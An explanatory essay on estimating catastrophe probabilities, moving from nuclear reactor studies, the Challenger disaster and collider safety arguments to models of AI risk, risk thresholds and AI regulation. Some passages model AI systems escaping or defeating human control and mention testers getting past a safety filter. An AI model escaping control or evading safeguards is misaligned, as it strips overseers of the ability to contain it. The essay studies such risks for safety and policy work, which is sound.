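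In January 1979 the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a new policy. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary and no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable, but it still supported wider use of the method. Staff could use the study to compare accident sequences or alternative designs, but not as the main basis for any decision. Anyone comparing nuclear risk with other risks had to mention how hard it is to be confident in estimates "well below the values set by experience".

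This distinction between relative and absolute figures makes sense for a fault tree. If every pump fails twice as often as estimated, the total is wrong, but the most dangerous sequence may well still rank first. Leaving out a common cause is worse, because it can also change the ranking.

### What Three Mile Island confirmed

Ten weeks later, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The pumps that supplied cooling water failed, and the backup pumps did not work because of a maintenance error. A relief valve then stuck open, but the control panel indicated that it was closed. Water escaped through it, and the operators, misled by their instruments, shut off pumps they needed.

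The accident supported several of the study's conclusions. Most safety work before 1975 focused on large pipe breaks, but Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error mattered more. They had also predicted that the reactor building would contain most of the radioactivity in such an accident, which it did. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the accident restored the study's credibility.

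However, the team had not identified the sequence that occurred at Three Mile Island. They had analysed only two reactors, neither of the same design, and their model had no branch in which operators misread a meter and turned off the pumps. The model was a good guide to which kinds of failure mattered but a poor guide to the specific ways people could cause them.

The accident is weaker evidence about the 1 in 20,000 estimate. The table compares that rate with the record, using rounded totals for operating experience. The world figures include Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, where three cores melted.

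| Record | Reactor-years | Observed | Expected at 1 in 20,000 | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States to March 1979 | 400 | 1 melt | 0.02 | 2% |
| United States to 2026 | 5,000 | 1 melt | 0.25 | 22% |
| World to 2026, counting accidents | 20,000 | 3 accidents | 1 | 8% |
| World to 2026, counting cores | 20,000 | 5 melts | 1 | 0.4% |

In 1979 the accident looked like strong evidence that the estimate was too low. After nearly fifty more years without another American meltdown, the estimate looks reasonable. But with only one accident in thousands of reactor-years, the true American rate could still be anywhere from about 1 in 900 to 1 in 200,000 per reactor-year.

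The last row overstates the evidence against Rasmussen's estimate because it treats the five meltdowns as independent. One tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima, so counting accidents is fairer than counting meltdowns. The worldwide record is also an imperfect test, because Rasmussen's team studied only American water-cooled reactors and Chernobyl's design was very different.

A 1990 NRC analysis of five plants drew on over 15 years of further research and operation, and found them somewhat safer than the 1975 study had. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), a group that campaigns for stricter nuclear safety, objects that such assessments assume workers make far fewer mistakes than they do. Workers' mistakes can be counted, so records can help settle this dispute.

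### The Space Shuttle

The Space Shuttle gave a much clearer test, because some of the early estimates were extreme. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. He reported that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on any given flight ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among NASA managers.

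*Challenger* was lost on the programme's 25th flight. The managers' estimate implied a 0.025 percent chance of losing at least one shuttle in 25 flights. The engineers' estimate implied a 22 percent chance, about 900 times higher. One accident was therefore enough to discredit the managers' estimate, whereas one meltdown had not discredited the reactor estimate. An estimate near zero is easy to refute once the event happens, but that is too late to warn anyone about it.

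When the shuttle programme was ending, NASA's analysts recalculated the risk of the early flights, including dangers that nobody had recognised at the time. They got about 1 in 10 per flight, ten times the engineers' figure. At that rate, the chance of completing the first 24 flights safely was 8 percent. The recalculated risk also comes from a model, but the early record could not rule it out, because 24 successes give a 95 percent upper bound of about 12 percent per flight. NASA made many safety changes during the programme and lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or 1 in 68.

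Estimates of shuttle risk were more objective than estimates of AI risk, but *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that this is a difference of degree. Nobody had run large statistical trials of shuttle launches either, so the estimates had to come partly from experts' qualitative judgement. That is fair, but the difference is large. Engineers could inspect the shuttle's seals after each flight and had seen damage before the accident, but nobody can inspect an AI system able to defeat human control before one exists.

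### Allowing for a mistake in the argument

A calculated probability assumes that the calculation is right. The philosophers and scientists Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the chance that it isn't. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

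A report gives only P(X given A), the probability of catastrophe X if the report's argument A is sound. Suppose a report puts this probability at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe if it is. The total probability is then just over one in a million, almost all of it from the chance that the argument is flawed. That is about a thousand times the report's figure.

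A 1 in 1,000 chance that the report has a serious flaw is a low estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that leading journals get. Errors can also occur in the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin underestimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years because physicists had not yet discovered radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left one reaction out of their model, so the bomb yielded 15 megatons when they had expected at most 8. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because two pieces of software used different units.

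The main test case is the fear that a particle collider could destroy the Earth. A 1999 analysis put one version of this risk below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of being wrong, which is far larger than the risk it was meant to measure.

The analysts were wrong to treat the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, because if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be around to observe it. The collider ran for five years before two other researchers corrected this mistake. Their figure was even lower, at less than one in a trillion a year, so the flaw had not hidden a real danger. But it showed that experts could miss a mistake in a safety argument even when the Earth's survival was at stake.

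*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a more extreme figure from the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a later collider would create a dangerous black hole. If there were a one in a million chance that the reasoning was wrong, and a one in a million chance of disaster in that case, the total probability would be 10⁻¹², 10²⁸ times higher than 10⁻⁴⁰.

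Ord and colleagues apply the same doubt to their own work. Even if there were a 90 percent chance that they were wrong, and so readers should accept reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate would still rise to about one in 10 million.

The correction barely changes an estimate of 10 percent if the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000. The total must stay between 9.99 and 10.09 percent, whatever the risk would be if the argument failed. But a causal model of AI catastrophe is much more likely to be wrong than a physics paper. It may omit causes, treat dependent events as independent or rest on guesses. The table shows what happens if the chance of a serious flaw is as high as 50 percent.

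| Model's estimate | Chance that the model is unsound | Risk if it is unsound | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a billion | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 10% | 0.1% | Anything from 0 to 100% | 9.99–10.09% |
| 10% | 50% | 1% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 50% | 40% | 25% |

When an estimate is tiny, almost any alternative is higher, so doubt about the argument raises the probability, but doubt about an estimate of 10 percent could raise or lower it. To use the formula then, an analyst has to decide what probability they would assign without the model and give it some weight. They could use, for example, a direct estimate that experts made before they saw the model.

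The correction matters most for the lowest estimates of AI risk. Thorstad's credences for Carlsmith's six premises multiply to 0.00002 percent. If there were a 10 percent chance that the reasoning behind them was badly wrong, and a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in that case, the total would be 0.1 percent, or 5,000 times higher. Thorstad may already have allowed for such mistakes, but then he would need to be extraordinarily confident that he had not made one.

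A second argument reduces the problem if it doesn't depend on the same assumptions. If two arguments each have a 10 percent chance of being flawed and their errors are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 percent. Physicists made two such arguments about black holes: that they would evaporate, and that even if they didn't, similar ones made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed certain stars. Ord and colleagues also recommend having other people repeat the calculation, and splitting the assessment between two teams that criticise each other's work. One team tries to assess the risk objectively, while the other tries to show that the danger is real.

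### How well the available methods perform

For their 2020 review, *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, SJ Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox collected 67 estimates of the likelihood of 13 existential hazards. Every source on AI relied at least partly on subjective opinion. They also rated ten estimation methods on rigour, handling of uncertainty, ease of use for a small research group, and usefulness for policy. These are their ratings for the methods closest to those used for AI.

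| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Survey of opinions | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured elicitation, such as Delphi | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Simple model using past data | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault tree | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian network | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |

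The ratings are informal judgements, and nobody could check them against past catastrophes. At the time, no one had used a Bayesian network to study existential risk directly, so the method's high ratings reflect its performance on other problems.

One case in the review shows how unreliable a model can be when data are scarce. Two groups used the same simple model to estimate the risk that research on dangerous influenza viruses would start a pandemic. The model multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it would spread. The groups' estimates differed by a factor of more than 10 million because they disagreed so much about the inputs.

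Seth Baum, who helped to build ASI-PATH, replied that many of the reviewed estimates were not probabilities of existential catastrophe. According to GCRI's summary of the reply, *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, researchers had often estimated the chance of an event such as nuclear war without estimating whether it would be severe enough to end civilisation. If a war has a 20 percent chance of happening and a 10 percent chance of ending civilisation if it happens, the relevant figure is 2 percent. Testing an estimate therefore includes checking that its last step meets the stated threshold for catastrophe.

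Baum also noticed that the methods rated highest for quality were the hardest to use, and concluded that good risk analysis has no shortcuts. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, agreed that this trade-off exists but thought researchers could easily improve both quality and ease of use. For example, they noted in their original review that a few hours of training with free tools can teach most people to judge how uncertain they are, yet few of those who had published estimates mentioned doing any.

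### Partial checks for an AI model

Nobody can show that a model of catastrophe is accurate without outcomes to compare it with, and the purpose of the model is to help prevent those outcomes. The 22 experts at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe could not resolve this basic difficulty, but they proposed several ways to test parts of a model.

The most direct test is a trial that measures one of the model's inputs. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the trial's result with the model's estimate before using the result to update the model. The two-branch model of mass deaths would have done badly, because it uses a sixfold increase in attackers' success, which is well above the upper limit from the laboratory trial of mid-2025 AI models. A model that passed would deserve more trust on that input, but its other inputs could still be badly wrong. No trial can measure how often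 people would contain a system able to defeat human control.

Trials may also become harder to run. To measure uplift, researchers need to know how well attackers do without AI, and Jackson and colleagues expect that baseline to disappear from real-world data as AI becomes part of ordinary work. Researchers might then have to recruit people and withhold AI from them.

Smaller incidents can test a model sooner than a catastrophe can. Suppose a model gives a 1 percent yearly chance of catastrophe from an escaped AI system, and assumes that people contain 49 of every 50 escapes. It then implies one escape every two years on average. The model gives a 95 percent chance of five years without a catastrophe, but only an 8 percent chance of five years without an escape. An analyst who saw no escapes in that time would have good reason to doubt the model, provided that someone would have noticed an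 escape.

The analyst could still keep the 1 percent estimate by assuming that escapes are ten times rarer and that each one is ten times more likely to end in catastrophe. Incident data are much more useful for testing how often a chain of events begins than for testing how it ends. In cybersecurity, where incidents are common, Jackson and colleagues warn that even testing against past data is difficult because sources report very different amounts of damage.

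Checking whether inputs keep the same ranking of importance with different experts is most useful when a model fails the check. If the most important input changes with each expert, the ranking is not a reliable guide to where to spend money. Passing doesn't show that the estimate is right, because if every expert overestimates each of six inputs in a chain by 50%, the ranking stays the same but the product is about 11 times too high.

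Jackson and colleagues also expect the field to need several models side by side. Meteorologists combine models by giving more weight to those that have predicted well, and they get new results to check them against every day. AI modellers have no such record, and forecasters' success on short-run questions has not been a useful guide to their long-run estimates of AI risk, so any weights would be largely guesswork.

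Comparing the models would still help, even without averaging them. If one model gives 2 percent and another gives 20, the modellers can swap assumptions between them one at a time until they find which assumption causes the gap. If the same safety measure comes out best in both models, a government may not need to settle the probability before choosing it. Agreement between models is good evidence only when they were developed separately, because models built on the same list of threats, panel of experts or published estimates can easily contain the same mistake.

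The workshop's most practical proposal is a log in which modellers would record the evidence for each input, how confident they are in it, and what news would make them change it. For SaferAI's assumption that defences stay fixed, they might write that the damage estimates should be revised if most software companies start using AI to find and repair their own flaws. Jackson and colleagues suggest updating a model when such news arrives, or when a much more capable AI system appears, rather than on a fixed date.

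A log would also have helped the reviewers of the 1975 reactor study, who could not trace its calculations. Modellers can use a log to see that an estimate is out of date, but an estimate may have been wrong from the start even if its assumptions all still hold. And modellers can record only the assumptions they know they are making. If it never occurred to Rasmussen's team that someone might turn the pumps off, they could not have logged the assumption that operators would leave them running.

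## Reporting the figure and deciding what it can support

The bow-tie model of lost human control gives a probability of 12.8 percent by 2070. The decimal place implies a precision that is hard to justify when more than half of the inputs have no direct source. An analyst could instead report an interval, a band of probabilities or a pair of bounds.

A single number is the easiest to use, because a decision-maker can multiply it by the loss a catastrophe would cause. But readers can't tell whether it comes from counts or guesses. An interval shows only the uncertainty that the analyst has modelled. The bow-tie's published interval of 11.3 to 14.4 percent, for example, widens to 6.4 to 23.5 percent if all the inputs move together instead of independently. An analyst who reports an interval should therefore explain how the inputs depend on one another and whether the range allows for mistakes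 in the model's structure.

### Bands that span a factor of ten

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) provides a workbook for its framework, PRA for AI. Assessors put each scenario into a likelihood band rather than giving it an exact probability. The top band runs from 1 in 10 to certainty, the next from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, and so on. They also choose one of six severity levels, which start at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths. A table converts each combination into a risk level from 0 to 9.

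The two-branch model of mass deaths gives a total between 3 and 9.7 percent, depending on how the branches are related and whether the leak for missing causes is zero or 5 percent. That whole range is in the band from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, so an assessor can report the band without settling those questions. But a leak of 5.5 percent would raise the highest total to 10.2 percent, which is in the next band up. Readers may greatly overestimate the difference between two estimates on either side of a band's edge.

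The scale is also too coarse to show much of the disagreement about AI. For an event that kills more than 500 million people, the top two probability bands both give the maximum risk level of 9, so a 2 percent chance gets the same rating as a 90 percent chance. The initial estimates of the sceptical and concerned forecasters, 0.1 and 25 percent, were 250-fold apart but would get risk levels of 8 and 9.

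The framework is also meant to find dangers that a list of familiar threats would miss. Assessors work through a taxonomy of a system's "aspects", which has four main categories:

- capabilities, such as planning
- domain knowledge, such as biochemistry
- affordances, meaning the tools, access and surroundings that let the system act
- impact domains, meaning the people, institutions and ecosystems it could harm.

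They imagine each aspect at its highest plausible level, with everything else unchanged, and ask what new harm would become possible. They consider harm from both competence and incompetence, since an AI system might plan a cyberattack very well or badly misunderstand the power plant it is running. They also look for dangerous combinations. For example, knowledge of software flaws matters more in a system with access to a company's network.

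The assessors then trace the steps from the system to the harm, or backward from the harm to the system, and record their evidence for each step. For example, if testers get past a safety filter in 30 percent of attempts, that is partial evidence about one step in a misuse scenario. Wisakanto and colleagues choose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. A systematic search should leave less risk outside the model, although it can't show that nothing is missing. A long list of detailed dangers may also push the estimates up, as it did in the experiments on unpacking.

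The final report card shows the highest risk level in each group of aspects, which can be lower than the level for the total risk. Suppose ten independent scenarios each have a 1 in 200 chance of killing 5 million people. Each has a risk level of 7, so the report card shows 7. But the chance that at least one of them happens is 4.9 percent, which corresponds to level 8. The rule for disagreements pushes the result upward, because assessors who still disagree after discussing their reasons enter the highest estimate.

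The bands' reference examples also need correcting. One example given for the band between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 is rolling a double six three times in a row. The true chance is 1 in 46,656, so an assessor who relied on this example could choose a band two levels too high.

### Belief and Plausibility

A band shows that an estimate is rough, but not how much of the uncertainty comes from a lack of evidence. Lohn, a researcher at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes two numbers to show this. Belief is the strength of the evidence that a catastrophe will happen. Plausibility is 100 percent minus the strength of the evidence that it won't, and ignorance is plausibility minus belief.

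In Lohn's example, someone has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The Belief that a star will come up is 1/6, because only one side is known to have a star. The Plausibility is 4/6, because all three unseen sides could have stars too. Someone who judged only by the three sides they had seen would put the probability at 1/3.

Combining the views of several experts is harder. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 15 percent and another at 20 percent. The analyst has to decide what the remaining 85 and 80 percent mean. If they represent pure ignorance, neither expert has any evidence against a catastrophe. The combined ignorance is then 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68, so Belief is 32 percent and Plausibility is 100 percent.

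If the remainders are evidence against a catastrophe, the experts partly contradict each other:

- both support a catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03
- both oppose it: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68
- they conflict: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

Under Dempster's rule, the analyst discards the conflict and rescales the rest, which gives a Belief of 0.03/0.71, or 4.2 percent. No ignorance remains, so Plausibility is also 4.2 percent. Under Yager's rule, the analyst counts the conflict as ignorance, so Belief is 3 percent and Plausibility is 3 + 29 = 32 percent.

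Lohn also considers an analyst who thinks each expert is only 30 percent reliable, and so treats 70 percent of each view as ignorance.

| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 32% | 100% |
| Evidence against | Dempster | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| Evidence against, experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 7.8% | 58% |
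| Evidence against, experts 30% reliable | Yager | 7.6% | 59% |
| Evidence against, experts 30% reliable | Logarithmic pooling | 5.2% | 75% |

Dempster's rule gives 4.2 percent, which is lower than either expert's answer. That makes sense if each expert has separate evidence against a catastrophe, but not if both have read the same papers. For experts who share their evidence, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which works more like an average.

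The meaning of the remainder matters even more in a larger group. If ten experts all say 20 percent, Dempster's rule gives a Belief of 89 percent if the other 80 percent is ignorance, and about one in a million if it is evidence against a catastrophe. Analysts therefore shouldn't convert published probabilities into Belief and Plausibility by guessing what the experts meant. Lohn recommends asking experts directly how strong the evidence is on each side.

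Lohn concedes that the rules can give strange and conflicting results, that no rule is always best, and that Belief and Plausibility are not always lower and upper bounds on the probability. Experts may also estimate Belief and Plausibility less accurately than probabilities, because they have had less practice. Lohn mainly aims to communicate risk more clearly, not to measure it more accurately.

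The two numbers can also leave a decision open. Suppose a safeguard is worth adopting only if the chance of catastrophe is above 10 percent. Yager's 3 and 32 percent fall on either side of that threshold, so the decision-maker still has to choose how to treat ignorance. High Plausibility alone is a poor reason to act, because any catastrophe that nobody has studied has a Plausibility of 100 percent.

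### The case against using the numbers in policy

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) argues that governments should not rely on such estimates at all. Forecasters can't base an estimate on how often similar events have happened, because nothing in the past closely resembles extinction caused by AI. They also lack a reliable theory to work from. Astronomers can use thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones occur, but no comparable theory covers technological progress and how governments respond to it. That leaves forecasters' own judgement, which is credible only if they have a good record on similar questions.

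Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nobody can check such a record for rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. If the true probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, showing that the first forecaster is better would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another.

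This example makes the problem look harder than it is, because few of its questions concern rare events. Suppose someone gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens. If 1 percent were right, that result would have only a 5 percent chance, so the forecaster is probably overestimating rare events. But a good record on 300 other rare events would be little evidence of skill at forecasting AI catastrophes, so the lack of similar cases remains a serious objection.

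Narayanan and Kapoor's political argument is that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. For example, a ban on openly releasing AI models would burden the people and companies that benefit from such releases. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a speculative probability can justify that. They also worry that even a 1 percent estimate seems to support drastic measures once someone multiplies it by billions of lives.

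They accept some forecasting. They think private companies may find risk estimates helpful, and that governments can use forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects. They want governments to choose policies that would do more good than harm even if the risk were negligible.

One reader replied that the same uncertainty undermines their own claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. When nobody knows how high the risk is, policies should also work well if it turns out to be high. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) defends probabilities for unique events and argues that they can be useful for policy. They complement tools such as scenario planning, in Hickman's view, and make it possible to see who predicts AI progress accurately. Being able to check accuracy is a good reason to publish forecasts of near-term progress,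 but it helps little in judging forecasts of extinction.

A stronger reply is that a decision can imply a probability even if nobody states one. Let p be the yearly chance of a catastrophe, L the damage it would do, r the share of the risk that a safeguard removes, and C the safeguard's yearly cost. On a simple comparison of costs and benefits, the safeguard is worth adopting if

p × r × L > C, or p > C/(r × L)

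If a safety measure costs $10 billion a year and would halve the risk of a catastrophe that does $10 trillion of damage, the break-even probability of the catastrophe is 0.2 percent a year. A government that rejects the measure as too expensive is acting as if the probability were lower than that. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) makes the related point that AI companies "necessarily accept some level of risk" when they decide to release a system.

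This reply doesn't make any particular estimate reliable, and a government might have other reasons to reject the safeguard, such as fairness. But the break-even probability shows how accurate an estimate has to be. A range of 0.3 to 3 percent a year would settle the question, even though the much narrower range of 0.1 to 0.4 percent would leave it open.

### How accurate an estimate must be for each use

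Jackson and colleagues argue that a model can be adequate for one purpose but not for another. The table lists four uses, starting with the least demanding.

| Use | What the model has to get right |
|---|---|
| Choosing what to measure next | Which uncertain inputs affect the total most |
| Ranking safeguards | Which safeguards reduce the risk more than others |
| Comparing AI with other risks | Roughly how large the total is |
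| Enforcing a legal limit | Whether the total is above or below the limit |

A mistake about what to measure next wastes research money, but the new measurement may still improve the model. Ranking safeguards requires a more accurate model, although an error that changes all their estimated benefits by the same proportion doesn't affect their order. If the defences in the power-grid example failed twice as often as the analyst thought, the total risk would double, but halving the chance of a break-in would still reduce that risk more than halving the chance of a state attack.

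Errors don't cancel so easily when an analyst compares AI with another danger, because the two estimates usually come from different methods. Suppose a model gives a 3 percent chance of an AI catastrophe and could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction. The true figure could be anywhere from 0.6 to 15 percent. That range is clearly above 0.001 percent, but if the other danger has a risk of 2 percent, the analyst can't tell which is more likely. The comparison also makes sense only if both estimates use the same deadline and threshold of harm.

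Enforcing a legal limit is the most demanding use of the figure. Jackson and colleagues think that lower bounds may be enough for choosing between safeguards, but that regulators may need cautious upper bounds to enforce a limit. A model that omits some kinds of attack can still help a company choose between defences against the others, but its total will be too low, so a regulator who relied on it might approve a dangerous system.

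### Risk thresholds

A risk threshold is a limit on how likely a given amount of harm may be. Koessler and colleagues give examples from other industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should be no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Two limits this far apart are useful when estimates are rough. If an estimate is well below the lower limit, the true risk could be several times higher and still be under the upper limit.

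Nobody can verify the aviation limit by test flights alone, because by the rule of three that would take 3 billion flight-hours without such a failure. Engineers also need to understand how the aircraft works. Touzet and colleagues reviewed five industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all of them combine probability estimates with fixed safety requirements. They want the same combination for AI, but developers can't yet give strong guarantees about systems whose inner workings they don't understand.

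Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to determine on their own whether a company should release a system. They recommend that companies set a risk threshold and use it to help choose a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a system needs stronger safeguards. Companies would rely mainly on the capability threshold, because testing what a system can do is easier than estimating the harm it will cause.

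For example, suppose the limit is a 1 percent chance that AI misuse kills more than 1 million people by the end of 2035. The misuse branch of the two-branch model has 20 attempts in which attackers use AI, and each success has a 0.1 chance of killing that many people. The limit therefore allows AI to raise the chance of success per attempt by at most 0.005, from 0.002 to 0.007. The company would need stronger safeguards for any system that makes attackers more than 3.5 times as likely to succeed.

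If there were 80 such attempts instead of 20, the limit would fall to 1.6 times. The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models gave an upper bound of 2.62 times. If that figure applied to whole attacks, it would be acceptable with 20 attempts but not with 80. The capability threshold therefore depends on the number of attempts, and estimates of that number vary greatly with the choice of reference class.

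Koessler and colleagues also warn that companies might produce artificially low estimates to stay under a limit. Someone has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much safeguards may cost and how to treat uncertainty. They think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate choice to set the limits. For now, they want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them.

### What the law requires and what developers publish

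Measure 3.3 of the European Union's Code of Practice covers risk modelling. The Code applies to companies that provide general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", a category that includes models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. It calls for "state of the art" methods but, according to Jackson and colleagues, does not define them, and experts don't agree on what they are.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish risk assessments and their plans for reducing the risks. According to Jackson and colleagues, the law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could "plausibly" contribute to a specified amount of harm, so it sets no numerical limit on probability. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to disclose safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents.

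At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. The agreement let them define the thresholds by a model's capabilities instead of its estimated risk, and Koessler and colleagues found that companies were increasingly doing so. In December 2025, Touzet and colleagues wrote that public attempts to estimate AI risk were still largely limited to measuring capabilities rather than the likelihood of harm, citing documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

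Publishing a probability could expose a developer to legal action or damage its reputation, especially if the developer had no remedy for the danger yet. Participants in a workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe suggested legally protecting developers who disclose risks in good faith, sharing general findings widely, and restricting detailed attack scenarios to trusted organisations. Touzet and colleagues outline a system in which developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. An audit would make it harder for a developer to stay under a limit by choosing convenient inputs, if the auditors could see the evidence for those inputs.
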